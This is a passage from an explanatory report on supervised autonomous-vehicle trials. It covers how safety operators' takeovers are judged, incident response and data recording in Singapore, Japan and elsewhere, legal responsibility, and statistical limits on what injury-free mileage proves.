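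A company can reduce the effect of hindsight by showing reviewers the video from the operator's viewpoint and stopping it just before the takeover. The reviewers write down what they would do and how sure they are, and only then see what happened and the simulation results. Mixing in clips from trips without a takeover would stop them from assuming that every clip leads to an emergency.

This also protects the trial. Operators who learn that colleagues get into trouble for every unnecessary takeover will start waiting for proof that one is needed, and by then it may no longer work, as the table of thresholds shows. After January, Pony.ai responded with a refresher course for all operators, which at least didn't single anyone out.

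### How to measure an operator's performance

Reviewers need to assess whether the operator noticed the problem, made a sensible choice and controlled the vehicle well, and no single measure covers all three.

| Measure | Useful for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first visible sign to first input | Speed of response | Leaves out hazards that the operator never noticed |
| Shortest time to collision after the takeover | How close the vehicle came to hitting something | May be short because the takeover began in a bad situation |
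| Variation in heading and speed | Smoothness | Penalises a necessary swerve or hard stop |
| Share of takeovers that avoid a collision | Results over many tests | Depends on how hard the scenarios are |
| Blind review of the decision | Judgement | Takes time, and reviewers may disagree |

Wang and Zhou's data show that time to collision is easy to misread. The pair looked at 2,031 takeovers in which the car was closing on the vehicle ahead. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system disengaged than in the five seconds before. Where the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

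The gap between the cars was already shrinking when drivers took over, and braking takes time to reverse that, so a smaller gap afterwards doesn't show that drivers usually made things worse. Without the takeover, the cars might have come even closer, or the system might have braked by itself. Only a counterfactual estimate can separate these possibilities.

*Ozone* (2026) describes a simulator experiment in which ten drivers each faced staged emergencies, with and without a display that pointed out hazards they seemed to have missed. The experiment measured variation in heading and speed, and the share of successful takeovers. These measures work well for comparing two conditions in identical traffic, but they would be poor for comparing two operators on the road, because one may have had to swerve around a cyclist while the other met no hazards.

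The judgement also depends on whom the operator is compared with. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) describes a simulated driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. Waymo says that such a driver "simply does not exist in the human population". The model can help show whether a collision was avoidable at all, but nearly every operator would fail if held to its standard. Other operators in the same trial are a fairer comparison.

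ComfortDelGro's *Behind Autonomous Vehicle Familiarisation* (2026) says the company reviews video from inside the cabin and has supervisors ride along. The video can be especially useful if reviewers also watch stretches where nothing happened, because they can see whether an operator checked the mirrors before a lane change or had a foot near the brake as the shuttle approached a school crossing. Operators probably behave better with a supervisor beside them, so recordings of trips without one are better evidence.

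### Why the number of disengagements tells you so little

Disengagements are easy to count, and California's latest annual reports cover more than 9 million miles of testing in the year to 30 November 2025 (California DMV, 2026). But a low disengagement rate is not necessarily a sign of a good vehicle or a calm operator.

The first difficulty is deciding which disengagements to count. California's definition, as it stood in 2024 in *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* (California Code of Regulations), leaves out routine exits from autonomous mode, while Waymo's Phoenix figures include them. The 27 Phoenix disengagements with simulated contact were less than 0.1% of the total, so there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one about every 230 miles.

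Fewer than one in 1,000 of the Phoenix disengagements led to contact in simulation, compared with about one in five of the manual disengagements that Google and Waymo had reported earlier. The software had improved, but most of the gap is probably because the Phoenix figure includes thousands of routine disengagements.

Wang and Zhou had to discard most of their 16,446 takeovers for a similar reason, keeping 6,206 after removing planned turns, lane changes, stops at lights and unclear cases. Counting every takeover as a problem would have been wrong in most cases.

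As with MultiCAV's takeovers, a falling disengagement count can result from better software or a less attentive operator, because missed takeovers are not counted. The operator's long glances at her phone on the night of the Tempe crash would not have appeared in a disengagement report.

Publishing takeover rates gives a company that wants a low number a reason to discourage takeovers or to classify them as unrelated to safety. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), which represents carmakers, told California that it doubted whether disengagements were a valid way to assess safety. Its members would prefer to report less, but they are right on this point. In April 2026 California adopted rules that expand reporting of collisions and miles travelled, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*.

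Counting only the takeovers that prevented a simulated collision would be more informative, but such cases are rare. Waymo's 27 cases, plus two real collisions that would have been worse without a takeover, work out to one event every 210,000 miles. The Straits Times reported that Singapore's 30 approved vehicles drove 189,300 km, or about 118,000 miles, in the first nine months of 2026. At Waymo's 2019 rate, that distance would produce about half an event, so a count of zero would be very weak evidence of how safe the vehicles are.

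A small trial can learn more by sorting every takeover by its cause and its place in the four-way table, and by including cases where the vehicle would have come uncomfortably close to someone without touching them. It also needs to check a random sample of the driving between takeovers. Otherwise, an operator who never intervenes will have a perfect record even if they were looking at a phone and missed moments when they should have taken over.

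## What must happen after an incident, and who is responsible?

After a collision or a near miss, the trial team has to make the vehicle safe, help people, call for assistance, save the records and notify the authorities. The company and the regulator then decide how much of the trial may continue, find the cause, correct it and judge when normal running can resume. In the first minutes, the operator does most of the work and may be badly shaken.

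### The first few minutes

The operator should first make sure the vehicle can't move off again. A shuttle that stopped for an obstacle may restart by itself once its sensors detect a clear path, so the operator needs to take it out of autonomous mode and apply the parking brake before getting out to help. If the shuttle is on tram tracks or a level crossing, getting the passengers off is the most urgent task.

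Some injuries take hours to show, so it is worth taking everyone's contact details, even if they all feel fine.

If anyone is hurt, the operator should call the emergency services before the control room. A lone operator can't give first aid and answer questions from headquarters at the same time, so the control room should handle the remaining calls. For the Greenwich trial, TRL agreed an emergency plan with the emergency services in advance and named the trial manager as the person in charge of any incident. The steward on board recorded the time of each incident or near miss, and the safety driver wrote the full report at the end of the session. The steward's note is a useful check because the driver may by then misremember the order of events.

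The Japanese city of Komatsu, which runs automated buses between its station and airport, followed a similar routine on 18 August 2026. A bus carrying 11 passengers scraped a kerb at the entrance to the station's bus rotary while driving itself, but nobody was hurt. According to the city's *自動運転バスの縁石との接触事故の発生と今後の対応について* (2026), staff stopped the bus at once, checked the passengers for injuries, called the police and put a replacement vehicle on the route.

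### Which mode was the Tokyo bus in?

At about 4.20pm on 27 February 2026, a shuttle bus on its way to Shin-Kiba station in Tokyo touched the kerb of the central reservation with its right front wheel. The bus was a Minibus 2.0 from the Japanese company Tier IV, with two passengers and a driver on board. The wheel was slightly scratched and nobody was hurt. In its notice that day, Tokyo's Bureau of Port and Harbor (2026) said it was still investigating the cause, including whether the bus had been in autonomous or manual mode.

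If the system was steering, every bus with the same software may have the fault, but if the driver was steering, the company needs to look at the controls, the training and the driver's condition. The bureau had to choose its precautions before it knew whether the system or the driver had been steering, and it replaced the bus with vehicles that had no automated driving functions.

Investigators may struggle to tell whether the driver or the software was in control, even when the recorder works properly. A driver can start turning the wheel before the system disengages, as many did in Wang and Zhou's data, so the driver and the software may both have been steering just before the impact. Investigators therefore need several records.

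| Record | What it can show | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mode changes | When the system gave up control | May come after the operator's first input |
| Pedal and steering inputs | Whether a person was pressing or turning, and how hard | A hand resting on the wheel can look like light steering |
| Commands from the automated driving system | What the software was telling the brakes and steering to do | Often only the developer can read them |
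| Video inside the cabin | The operator's hands and gaze | The pedals may be out of view |
| Video outside | Other road users and the vehicle's position | Wide lenses distort distance |

Comparing a command with the vehicle's response is often the most useful test. In November 2021, Shizuoka Prefecture in Japan was testing remote driving on a public road in Ito. The driver's seat was empty, and a safety attendant sat beside it. On a downhill stretch, the radio signal weakened and the remote operator's picture broke up. The operator braked, but the vehicle didn't respond. The attendant noticed and pressed the vehicle's own brake. The vehicle slowed, but a moment later its left mirror touched a pedestrian, who was unhurt.

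To reconstruct the contact with a pedestrian, Shizuoka Prefecture's *歩行者との接触事案の原因究明及び再発防止対策について* compared the vehicle's speed with the remote operator's speed commands over time. A gap between the two shows when the operator lost control of the vehicle. A record of the driving mode alone would have shown "remote" throughout, with no sign of a problem.

### What the recorder has to capture

The Ministry of Transport's *Road Traffic (Autonomous Motor Vehicles) Rules 2017* require every trial vehicle in Singapore to have a data recorder that runs whenever the vehicle is in use, in autonomous or manual mode. It must record the time, the driving mode, sensor data, the type of each operator override, and video from inside the cabin and to the front and rear. The cabin video must show the people on board, the steering wheel and part of the windscreen. The company must keep the data for at least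 three years and may not edit it.

These requirements would probably settle a question like the one in Tokyo, unless the mode changed within a second or so of the impact. However, the recorder has to log speed and position only twice a second. At 25 km/h, a shuttle travels 3.5 m between readings, which is too coarse to show when it began to brake. The UK government recommends 10 readings a second, which would reduce the gap to 0.7 m. The Singapore rules also don't specifically mention pedal positions or the force on the steering wheel, and the required camera view leaves out the pedals, so an investigator may learn that the operator overrode the system by braking, but not how hard they braked.

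Synchronised clocks matter as much as the sampling rate. If the cabin camera's clock and the vehicle's differ by half a second, an operator who moved before the shuttle braked could appear to have moved afterwards, or the other way round. An error of that size could change whether the operator in Punggol on 5 November appears to have acted after the shuttle or at the same time. Companies can set every device from satellite time, and investigators can check the clocks against an event that both the camera and the vehicle's log recorded, such as the hazard lights coming on.

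Under a narrower rule in Germany's Road Traffic Act, cars with highly or fully automated driving functions must store the time and position whenever control passes between driver and system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system has a technical fault. The data must normally be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. This data is enough to show whether the driver or the system was supposed to be driving, but not how well either drove.

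The team should copy the records before anyone repairs, updates or reuses the vehicle, because some recorders overwrite old data and restarting a computer can erase data in its temporary memory. The team should also take the operator's account before showing them the video, because watching it could change what they remember.

### Who has to be told, and how soon?

The deadlines vary from immediate notification to several weeks.

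| Place and recipient | What triggers the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, LTA | A malfunction of the automated driving system, or an accident with death, injury or property damage | Whatever LTA sets |
| Great Britain, police | Injury to someone else, or damage to their property, if the driver has not given the required details at the scene | As soon as reasonably practicable, and within 24 hours |
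| Germany, police or the injured party | An accident, if someone involved has lawfully left before the others could establish their identity | Without delay |
| United States, NHTSA | A crash with a death, someone taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist hit, an airbag deployed or a vehicle towed away | Five calendar days after the company learns of it |
| United States, NHTSA | Certain less serious crashes with property damage | The 15th of the following month |

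The British and German duties in the table come from ordinary traffic law, so they apply to anyone at the wheel. A trial permit may add other duties. In Singapore, a company that fails to notify LTA faces a fine of up to S$1,000 for a first offence. This would hardly deter a firm the size of Grab, so LTA's power to suspend the trial matters far more.

The American reporting duties come from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost a company up to $27,874 a day. The order covers developers, equipment makers and companies that run the vehicles. It also treats a prototype as an automated driving system if the finished product is meant to be one, so a developer can't avoid the stricter rules by calling a supervised vehicle Level 2.

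A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. Without this rule, a company could leave out crashes in which the operator took over just before impact, which are some of the most informative in a trial. The Punggol collision of 17 January would have qualified. Because no other vehicle was involved, even slight damage would have been reportable, and the report would have been due in mid-February.

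The near miss of 5 November would not have qualified, because there was no contact. Commenters had suggested widening the order, but NHTSA rejected the idea in its May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), partly because reporting near misses and successful automated interventions would add to companies' work. The agency kept the order unchanged and plans to make it a permanent regulation.

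NHTSA's argument is reasonable for a national system that has taken in thousands of reports, since there is no agreed threshold for how close a near miss has to be. But the argument works poorly for small trials with operators on board. These trials have few collisions, and a good operator turns some would-be collisions into near misses, so a regulator that collects only collision reports learns least about the trials whose operators perform well.

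The definition of a crash requires an impact between a vehicle and another road user or property. Read literally, it excludes a passenger who falls when a shuttle brakes hard, even if an ambulance takes them to hospital. A fall like the one in Columbus, which led NHTSA to suspend EasyMile's passenger service, might not trigger a report today. NHTSA could still learn of such a fall from a complaint or the news, and companies must report safety defects separately.

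Singapore's rule would cover the fall in Columbus because it includes bodily injury. The rule is less clear about near misses. If a shuttle tracks a child correctly but turns too close to her, its makers might argue that nothing malfunctioned. LTA can address this by attaching conditions to each trial and using the vehicle data it already collects every day.

### How much of the trial should stop?

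In Singapore, the pauses LTA has used in response to incidents have varied widely in extent. Within two days of the January collision, all of ComfortDelGro's autonomous vehicles in Punggol were under a *safety timeout*, a temporary halt to autonomous running, which ended on 30 January. Grab's shuttles kept running throughout. Sun Xueling, the senior minister of state for transport, explained in The Straits Times' *LTA findings on autonomous vehicle accident in Punggol to be shared* that Grab's shuttles had a different operating company, software and type of vehicle.

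These are good reasons if the suspected cause is a software fault. They are weaker for the cause LTA's review eventually found, an operator mistaking a correct lane change for a fault, because an operator at Grab could make the same mistake. Grab's operators could also have learned from the procedures that LTA reviewed with ComfortDelGro.

The pauses in November were much narrower. CNA reports that LTA told Grab to stop testing at junctions like the one on Punggol Field Walk, and told ComfortDelGro to stop making U-turns at one junction in Punggol Field. By December, Grab's pause covered all similar junctions with traffic lights and pedestrian crossings. Other testing could continue.

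Pausing only the manoeuvre that went wrong is easier to justify when investigators know which one it was. The rest of the trial can continue, and operators stay in practice. But the cause may not be limited to that manoeuvre. If the shuttle failed to predict that a waiting child would step out, it might make the same mistake on a straight road beside a school. Until engineers have ruled that out, operators need a warning about every place where people wait at the kerb.

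LTA has the legal power to take either approach. Under the 2017 rules, it may suspend all or part of a trial. It must normally give the company at least 14 days to object, unless the company has broken its conditions or LTA considers that continuing would be against the public interest. Changing a trial's conditions also takes at least 14 days, so a partial suspension is the quicker way to close one type of junction to the trial.

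After the kerb strike, Tokyo postponed a trial on a different service, its Toei buses, because that trial used the same type of system, according to The Machine Record's *A Tokyo Metropolitan Government autonomous-function shuttle bus struck a median-strip curb*. The trial had been due to begin on 1 March. Postponing it was sensible, since nobody yet knew which mode the shuttle bus had been in when it hit the kerb. A delay of a few weeks does much less harm than finding the same fault with more passengers on board.

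### From finding a cause to running again

Komatsu's August kerb strike was its second in just over three months. On 13 May, an empty bus had scraped a kerb in the same rotary. According to Komatsu City, the logs had shown by the next day that the automated driving system steered late. The investigators then inspected the steering equipment from the wheel to the tyres and re-enacted the incident, first at the bus company's depot and then over three days in the rotary. On 28 July, Komatsu City (2026) published the results and its decision to resume service.

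Three weeks later, the next bus hit the kerb. The second strike happened near the entrance to the rotary and may have had another cause, so it doesn't prove that the first correction failed. But the city had allowed the bus to drive itself, with passengers, through the place where it had recently gone wrong. Having the driver steer through the rotary for the first few weeks would have taken little extra effort, and engineers could have compared the software's intended path with the driver's on every trip.

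After the Hachioji crash of August 2025, in which a bus on trial swerved into a tree, investigators identified the software's design flaw from its logs and reproduced it in simulation. According to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government, the flaw had been there since the system was developed. The same bus model had already obtained Level 4 approval elsewhere, so earlier approval did not guarantee that the software was sound.

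In December 2025, the Tokyo Metropolitan Government announced corrections that go well beyond repairing the flaw. They include a separate collision avoidance function, a limit on sudden steering by the system, stricter checks when choosing a vehicle and before each run, and advance training for the person it calls the "fail-safe driver". The limit on steering is especially useful because it will give the operator more time to respond if another fault sends the bus the wrong way.

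A trial can resume under tighter conditions before investigators have fully explained the incident, provided those conditions would protect people whichever explanation turns out to be right. Toyota restarted its Paralympic village shuttles with extra safeguards five days after one hit an athlete, and the official inquiry reported two years later.

That inquiry is also a good model for reporting uncertain findings. Japan's automated vehicle accident investigation committee (2023) uses a fixed phrase for each of four levels of confidence, from definite facts to possibilities that are not especially likely. LTA did well to publish its January findings in 12 days, but a scale like this would have shown how confident it was when it used the word "likely" in its simulation result.

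### Singapore's first AV Pulse Report

LTA published its first Autonomous Vehicle Pulse Report on 4 December 2026 and plans to issue one every quarter, with the next due by February 2027. The reports cover passenger, delivery and road-sweeping vehicles. The first gives operating figures from January to September and describes seven incidents, four of which happened after September. The Straits Times reported LTA's findings on each incident.

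| Date in 2026 | Company | What happened | Finding by 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August | ComfortDelGro | A car hit the back of a shuttle that had slowed to check for traffic | Shuttle not at fault |
| 13 August | Grab | A shuttle braked as it approached a green light, and two vehicles behind had to brake | Traffic violation; still under review |
| 25 September | Grab | A car hit the back of a shuttle that had stopped to give way | Shuttle not at fault |
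| 31 October | ComfortDelGro | A shuttle stopped in a yellow box behind a motorcycle | Traffic violation; software changed; still under review |
| 5 November | Grab | A shuttle turned left as a girl stepped onto the crossing | Under review |
| 5 November | ComfortDelGro | A shuttle slowed partway through a U-turn as another vehicle approached | Under review |
| 6 November | ComfortDelGro | A shuttle abandoned a lane change halfway, and the vehicle behind had to slow | Under review |

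The report records no accidents in the first nine months of the year. The Business Times' *Singapore autonomous vehicles complete 35,600 rides accident-free in 9M 2026* (2026) explains that LTA uses the Traffic Police's definition, which counts a road incident as an accident only if someone is injured or killed. The two rear-end collisions and the January collision with the road divider therefore don't count. The kerb strikes in Tokyo and Komatsu wouldn't count either, but the Hachioji crash would, because three people had minor injuries.

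LTA has a fair reason for this choice, since the police use the same definition for vehicles with human drivers. But whether an incident meets the definition depends on luck as well as driving. If a shuttle hits a divider, the driving error is the same whether or not someone on board hurts their head.

The January collision isn't among the seven incidents either, because they start in August. The operating figures go back to January, so a reader could easily assume the list covers the same nine months. LTA had already published its findings on the collision, but someone relying on the quarterly report would not learn of the one known Punggol case in which a takeover ended in a crash. A single list of collisions since the trial began would fix this.

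The incidents LTA did include are useful. In August, a shuttle braked for a green light. Nobody was hurt, but a vehicle close behind could have hit the shuttle, much as the tram did in Gothenburg. LTA also published unflattering cases before it had finished reviewing them. An American regulator relying on NHTSA's order would have received no report of the five incidents without contact, and perhaps none of the August collision, in which a car hit a shuttle and left only minor scratches on it.

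The report would be more useful for judging safety operators if it gave the driving mode and any takeover for every incident. In The Straits Times' account, only the entry for 5 November on Punggol Field Walk describes an operator braking or steering. Readers can't tell whether the operators in the other six cases chose not to intervene, had no time, or did something that nobody mentioned. The Straits Times reports that LTA will consider adding other measures as the trials expand, and publishing these details would be a good first step.

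### Where the law places responsibility

An incident can lead to a compensation claim, a prosecution or the loss of a permit, and each may fall on a different party. Singapore's 2017 rules place the regulatory duties on the "specified person", whom the Ministry of Transport defines as whoever the Land Transport Authority has authorised to run the trial. That party must keep the vehicle in good condition and the automated driving system working properly. It must also have liability insurance or, if it can't get any, deposit at least S$1.5 million.

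The rules give the developer no separate duties. A transport company that runs somebody else's software therefore answers to LTA for a system it may be unable to inspect. It needs a contract that gives it the logs, prompt warning of known faults and a right to stop using the software. The American order avoids part of this problem by requiring the developer to report directly.

In Germany, the keeper of a vehicle, usually the company that runs it, owes compensation for injuries even if it did nothing wrong. The driver is also liable but can avoid liability by showing they were not at fault. Across the European Union, a new Product Liability Directive will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, so a person injured by a defective driving system could claim against its developer without proving negligence.

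Operators are most exposed under criminal law. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates an immunity for the person in the driving seat while an authorised vehicle drives itself, but it does not cover prototypes that are not yet authorised. The operator of such a prototype is still responsible for watching the road and obeying traffic law. Komatsu's notices likewise describe its buses as running at Level 2, with the driver doing the driving. The driver was legally in charge in May even though the software was slow to steer.

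After the Tempe crash, Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors concluded in 2019 that there was no basis for charging the company. The operator was the only person to face criminal charges and received probation, despite having had no say in how many people sat in the car or whether its emergency braking was switched on.

### Should the operator take the blame?

A collision in central Tokyo on 10 March 2020 shows how difficult this can be. A Navya shuttle preparing for a trial in the Marunouchi district was pulling over to the left, towards a stop, when it detected a parked car and began to slow. Its detection of the car then briefly became unstable, and it sped up. The operator applied a weak manual brake, then changed to a strong one about half a second later. The shuttle was still braking when it hit the car.

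MLIT published the findings in an annex. Navya examined the logs, ran simulations and tested a real vehicle. It found no fault in the shuttle and concluded that the collision would not have happened if the operator had left the braking to the system or pressed the emergency stop immediately. Just after the operator intervened, the shuttle detected the car again and issued a strong braking command, but the weak manual brake cancelled it. The company running the trial, now called BOLDLY, listed the operator's intervention as the direct cause and the unstable detection as the reason the operator intervened.

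The case against the operator is that a trained person should know which control stops the shuttle fastest and use it when a collision is close. Using the weak brake first let the shuttle travel further before stopping. At 10 km/h, for example, a shuttle covers 1.4 m in half a second. If companies never hold operators to account for such errors, they may be slow to notice that someone is unsuited to the job.

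The case for the operator seems stronger when you imagine being in the shuttle. It had just accelerated towards a parked car, and the operator braked, as most drivers would, rather than risk waiting for it to recover. The shuttle's designers had allowed a gentle press to cancel a much stronger automatic stop. If the shuttle had obeyed the stronger braking command, the operator would probably have avoided the car with the same reactions. Navya, which designed the shuttle, reached a verdict of "no fault", which is correct only in the sense that the shuttle worked as designed.

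A fair test of whether to discipline an operator is whether another with the same training would probably have done the same. If so, disciplining one person leaves the next equally likely to make the mistake, and the company should change the controls or the training instead. This applies to the Marunouchi operator and, based on what LTA has published, to the one on Edgedale Plains. It does not apply to the Uber operator who streamed a television show, because Uber had clearly forbidden phones and most operators could have followed the rule.

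Even when an operator has broken a rule, the company shares responsibility if it knew that operators were breaking it and rarely checked. The company also has a practical reason to be careful with blame. Investigators can learn much about a takeover only from the operator, such as what the operator noticed and why it looked wrong. An operator who expects to lose their job may leave out a hesitation that would have explained the crash. A company can promise not to punish honest mistakes that operators report promptly, while keeping the right to act on deliberate rule-breaking. It can't promise immunity from prosecution, though, so an operator involved in a serious injury may reasonably want a lawyer before giving a full account.

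## How can a trial show that vehicle and operator together are safe enough?

A company that runs a supervised trial has to persuade road authorities, insurers and the public that its vehicle and operator are safe enough together. Prototypes make mistakes and trained operators miss things, so neither good driving by the vehicle nor good operator training is enough to show this. An injury-free record isn't enough either, at least for a trial the size of Singapore's. Its vehicles drove 189,300 km in the first nine months of 2026 without an injury accident, but a fleet ten times as dangerous as human drivers would have had an even chance of doing the same.

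### What goes into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a trial is acceptably safe in a particular place. BSI first published Britain's specification for safety cases as *PAS 1881:2020 Assuring the safety of automated vehicle trials and testing* (2020). It requires the company running the trial to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means taking every precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes.

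For a trial with a safety driver, the 2020 edition requires the company to explain how it counters complacency, distraction and fatigue, and how it monitors the driver's performance. The company also needs evidence that the driver has enough time to diagnose a problem and respond safely.

Whether an operator can take over safely also depends on the route. BSI recommends evidence that an operator can correct the vehicle's path without leaving the route or raising the risk of a collision. A road that is wide enough for a shuttle driving itself can be too narrow for an operator who takes the wheel halfway through a lane change, as the operator did on Edgedale Plains in January.

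Several outsiders may examine the document. According to TRL's *Assuring the safety of connected and automated vehicle trials*, local authorities are likely to ask for at least the route assessment and the emergency plan, while insurers look at the operating limits, the safety driver's training and the safety of the system. The UK code of practice also calls for a shortened public version. However, the company writes and owns the document, so any outside review is limited by the evidence the company includes.

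### Why the operator's performance needs its own evidence

A company might treat the operator as a safety measure that simply works, like a seat belt. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the vehicle and the supervisor form one combined system, so the safety case has to support three claims:

- the supervisor is alert and can respond in time
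- the supervisor manages failures adequately
- the vehicle fails in ways that a person can effectively supervise

Each claim can fail separately. The Uber operator in Tempe was not watching the road. The operator in Marunouchi was watching and reacted, but used the weaker brake first. In Gothenburg, the driver saw the oncoming tour bus and slowed down, but could have prevented the collision only by predicting that the software would overreact.

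Companies are most likely to overlook the last claim, because it is about both the vehicle and the operator. A vehicle that fails only once a month has an impressive record, but it is nearly impossible to supervise if it fails without warning and leaves the operator half a second to react. Koopman (2019), summarizing the argument, writes that the pattern of failures must be "appropriate", rather than that failures must be rare.

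### A rate of harm for the pair

Suppose the vehicle would cause harm $\lambda$ times per kilometre if nobody intervened, and the operator fails to prevent a fraction $q$ of those harms. Then $\lambda q$ harms per kilometre still occur, which is the product that Koopman and Osyk describe.

Operators can also cause harm by taking over when the vehicle would have coped. If they make $\mu$ needless takeovers per kilometre and each has a chance $r$ of causing harm, this adds $\mu r$. The total is

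$$H = \lambda q + \mu r.$$

For example, a shuttle might have 1,000 collisions per million km by itself. If its operator misses one failure in 100, 10 of those collisions remain. If the operator also takes over needlessly every 100 km, and one such takeover in 10,000 ends in a collision, that adds one more. The shuttle and operator together would then have 11 collisions per million km.

These numbers are invented, but they show why discouraging takeovers is risky. If the company persuaded this operator never to take over needlessly, it would prevent one collision per million km. But if the operator also became slightly slower to act on real failures, raising $q$ from 1% to 1.2%, that would add two collisions over the same distance.

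A company should do this calculation separately for injuries and for minor damage. Otherwise a scraped bumper counts as much as an injured child.

### How a better vehicle can make a trial more dangerous

As engineers fix faults, $\lambda$ falls. But operators pay less attention to a vehicle that rarely fails, so $q$ tends to rise. The table continues the example, with rates per million km and $r$ fixed at one in 10,000.

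| Stage | Failures ($\lambda$) | Missed ($q$) | Needless takeovers ($\mu$) | Collisions ($H$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 11 |
| Middle | 200 | 10% | 2,000 | 20.2 |
| Late | 10 | 30% | 500 | 3.05 |

In the middle stage, the shuttle fails a fifth as often, but the trial has nearly twice as many collisions. The improvement would have reduced collisions only if $q$ had stayed below about 5%.

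The "valley of degraded supervision" is Koopman's name for the stage when a vehicle still fails too often to be safe by itself but too rarely to keep a person alert. Supervision has to become stricter as the vehicle goes from immature to moderately mature, and can relax only when the vehicle on its own is nearly as safe as an ordinary driver. Koopman calls the intuition that a company can relax supervision as its software improves dangerously incorrect.

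Koopman's curves, like the table, are hypothetical, and nobody seems to have measured how $q$ changes as $\lambda$ falls within a single trial. The valley might be shallow for a company that enforces its phone rule and stages frequent unannounced faults. Still, research on complacency suggests the trend Koopman describes, so a safety case that assumes $q$ stays constant throughout a trial needs to justify that assumption.

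Real failures can become very rare. At the rate in Waymo's Phoenix record, an operator who supervised 150 km a day, 250 days a year, would need to prevent or reduce a collision about once every nine years.

### What 189,300 km without an injury proves

News accounts differ on which vehicles drove the 189,300 km. Wong (2026), in *Singapore AVs log 35,600 rides accident-free in 9M 2026*, attributes the whole distance to passenger vehicles. According to Xinhua's *Singapore's autonomous vehicles travel 189,300 km in first 9 months of 2026* (2026), 24 passenger vehicles drove about 183,600 km and six logistics and utility vehicles drove the other 5,700 km. The difference is only 3%, so it barely affects the statistics.

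For comparison, Wong gives 7,712 accidents on Singapore's roads in 2025, or 0.37 per million km. At that rate, 189,300 km would produce

$$0.37 \times 0.1893 \approx 0.07$$

accidents. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate $R$, the chance of having none over a distance $d$ is $e^{-Rd}$.

| True rate per million km | Compared with human drivers | Chance of no injury accident in 189,300 km |
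|---|---|---|
| 0.185 | Half | 97% |
| 0.37 | Equal | 93% |
| 3.7 | 10 times | 50% |
| 15.8 | 43 times | 5% |

The last row is the 95% upper bound, the highest rate that the record doesn't rule out at that confidence level. Setting $e^{-Rd}$ to 0.05 gives $R \approx 3/d$. For the passenger vehicles alone, the bound is 16.3. The record is therefore good evidence that the trial is not a disaster, but it can't show whether the vehicles are safer than human drivers.

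The vehicles would have to drive 8.1 million km without an injury accident to bring the bound down to the human rate. They drove 98,700 km in the third quarter, according to CNA's *Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA's first report* (2026), and at that pace 8.1 million km would take about 20 years. CNA's *First autonomous shuttle service in Punggol to open to public* (2025) reported that Singapore had aimed for 100 to 150 vehicles by the end of 2026. With 150 vehicles, each driving the same distance per quarter as the vehicles do now, it would take about four years. Even then, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing, because it would average three injury accidents over that distance.

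Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so vehicles must drive much farther to show how often they cause them. The research institute RAND calculated that vehicles might need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability, according to the abstract Schneier quotes in *AI vs. Human Drivers*.

### Why the real uncertainty is larger

The human accident rate covers all of Singapore's traffic, including motorcycles, expressways and driving at night, while shuttles on short suburban routes drove most of the autonomous distance. The human rate on those streets at the same hours could be higher or lower. The human rate also counts a collision between two cars as one accident, so a fairer benchmark for the accidents a fleet is involved in might be nearly twice as high.

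The calculation also assumes that failures are random and independent. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) object that some failures are neither, and that safety depends largely on unusual cases that driving long distances is likely to miss. The passenger vehicles' 183,600 km equals about 15,000 laps of a 12 km loop. Over those laps, the shuttles pass the same junctions thousands of times but may never encounter a fallen tree or a child on a crossing at the wrong moment. A software update or a new route also makes some of the earlier distance less relevant.

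Pooling distance across companies doesn't solve the problem, because a good record for one system doesn't show that another is safe. The California DMV reported at least 14 million km of testing in one year, well above 8.1 million km, but many different systems drove that distance.

Most importantly, the Singapore record covers vehicles with operators. The bound of 15.8 applies to $\lambda q + \mu r$, so if operators miss one failure in ten, the vehicles alone could average up to 158 injury accidents per million km.

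Some records are even narrower. The shuttle service in Jacksonville, Florida, drove more than 61,000 miles (98,000 km) in autonomous mode in its first year without a safety incident caused by the automated driving system, according to Metro Magazine's *Florida's JTA Marks One Year NAVI Anniversary* (2026). Even if there had been no incidents of any kind, the upper bound would be about 31 incidents per million km. Counting only incidents caused by the system also leaves out $\mu r$ entirely. The January collision in Punggol wouldn't count, because LTA attributed it to the operator's intervention.

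### Evidence that a small trial can collect

A small trial will have too few injuries to measure $H$ directly, but it can estimate each part of the formula.

| Part | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda$, harmful failures | Takeovers that reviewers judge necessary, plus failures nobody caught | Depends on assumptions in the simulations |
| $q$, share missed | Unannounced faults on a closed track | Operators are probably more alert there than on the road |
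| $\mu$, needless takeovers | Takeovers that reviewers judge needless | Operators may not report them all |
| $r$, harm per needless takeover | Track tests of takeovers during turns and lane changes | Harm is rare, so it takes many tests |

Suppose a trial the size of Singapore's had four takeovers that, according to counterfactual simulation, prevented a collision. At 95% confidence, the rate of such rescues would be at most about 48 per million km. Suppose its operators also handled all 59 staged faults, enough to show that $q$ is below 5%. Missed failures would then cause at most about 2.5 collisions per million km. Even with no collisions, the distance driven could show only that the collision rate was below 15.8 per million km.

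The gain depends on two strong assumptions, that the simulations are right about all four takeovers and that the operators are as alert on the road as on the track. The two bounds together give only about 90% confidence, and the trial still has to add $\mu r$. Showing that $q$ is below 1%, the figure in the early stage of the example, would take 299 staged faults without a miss.

Harm from needless takeovers is the hardest part to estimate. If the distance reported for Singapore includes the road tests in January, one collision after a needless takeover suggests a $\mu r$ of about 5 per million km, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 29. A company could narrow that interval by measuring on a closed track how often operators lose control when they take over during a lane change.

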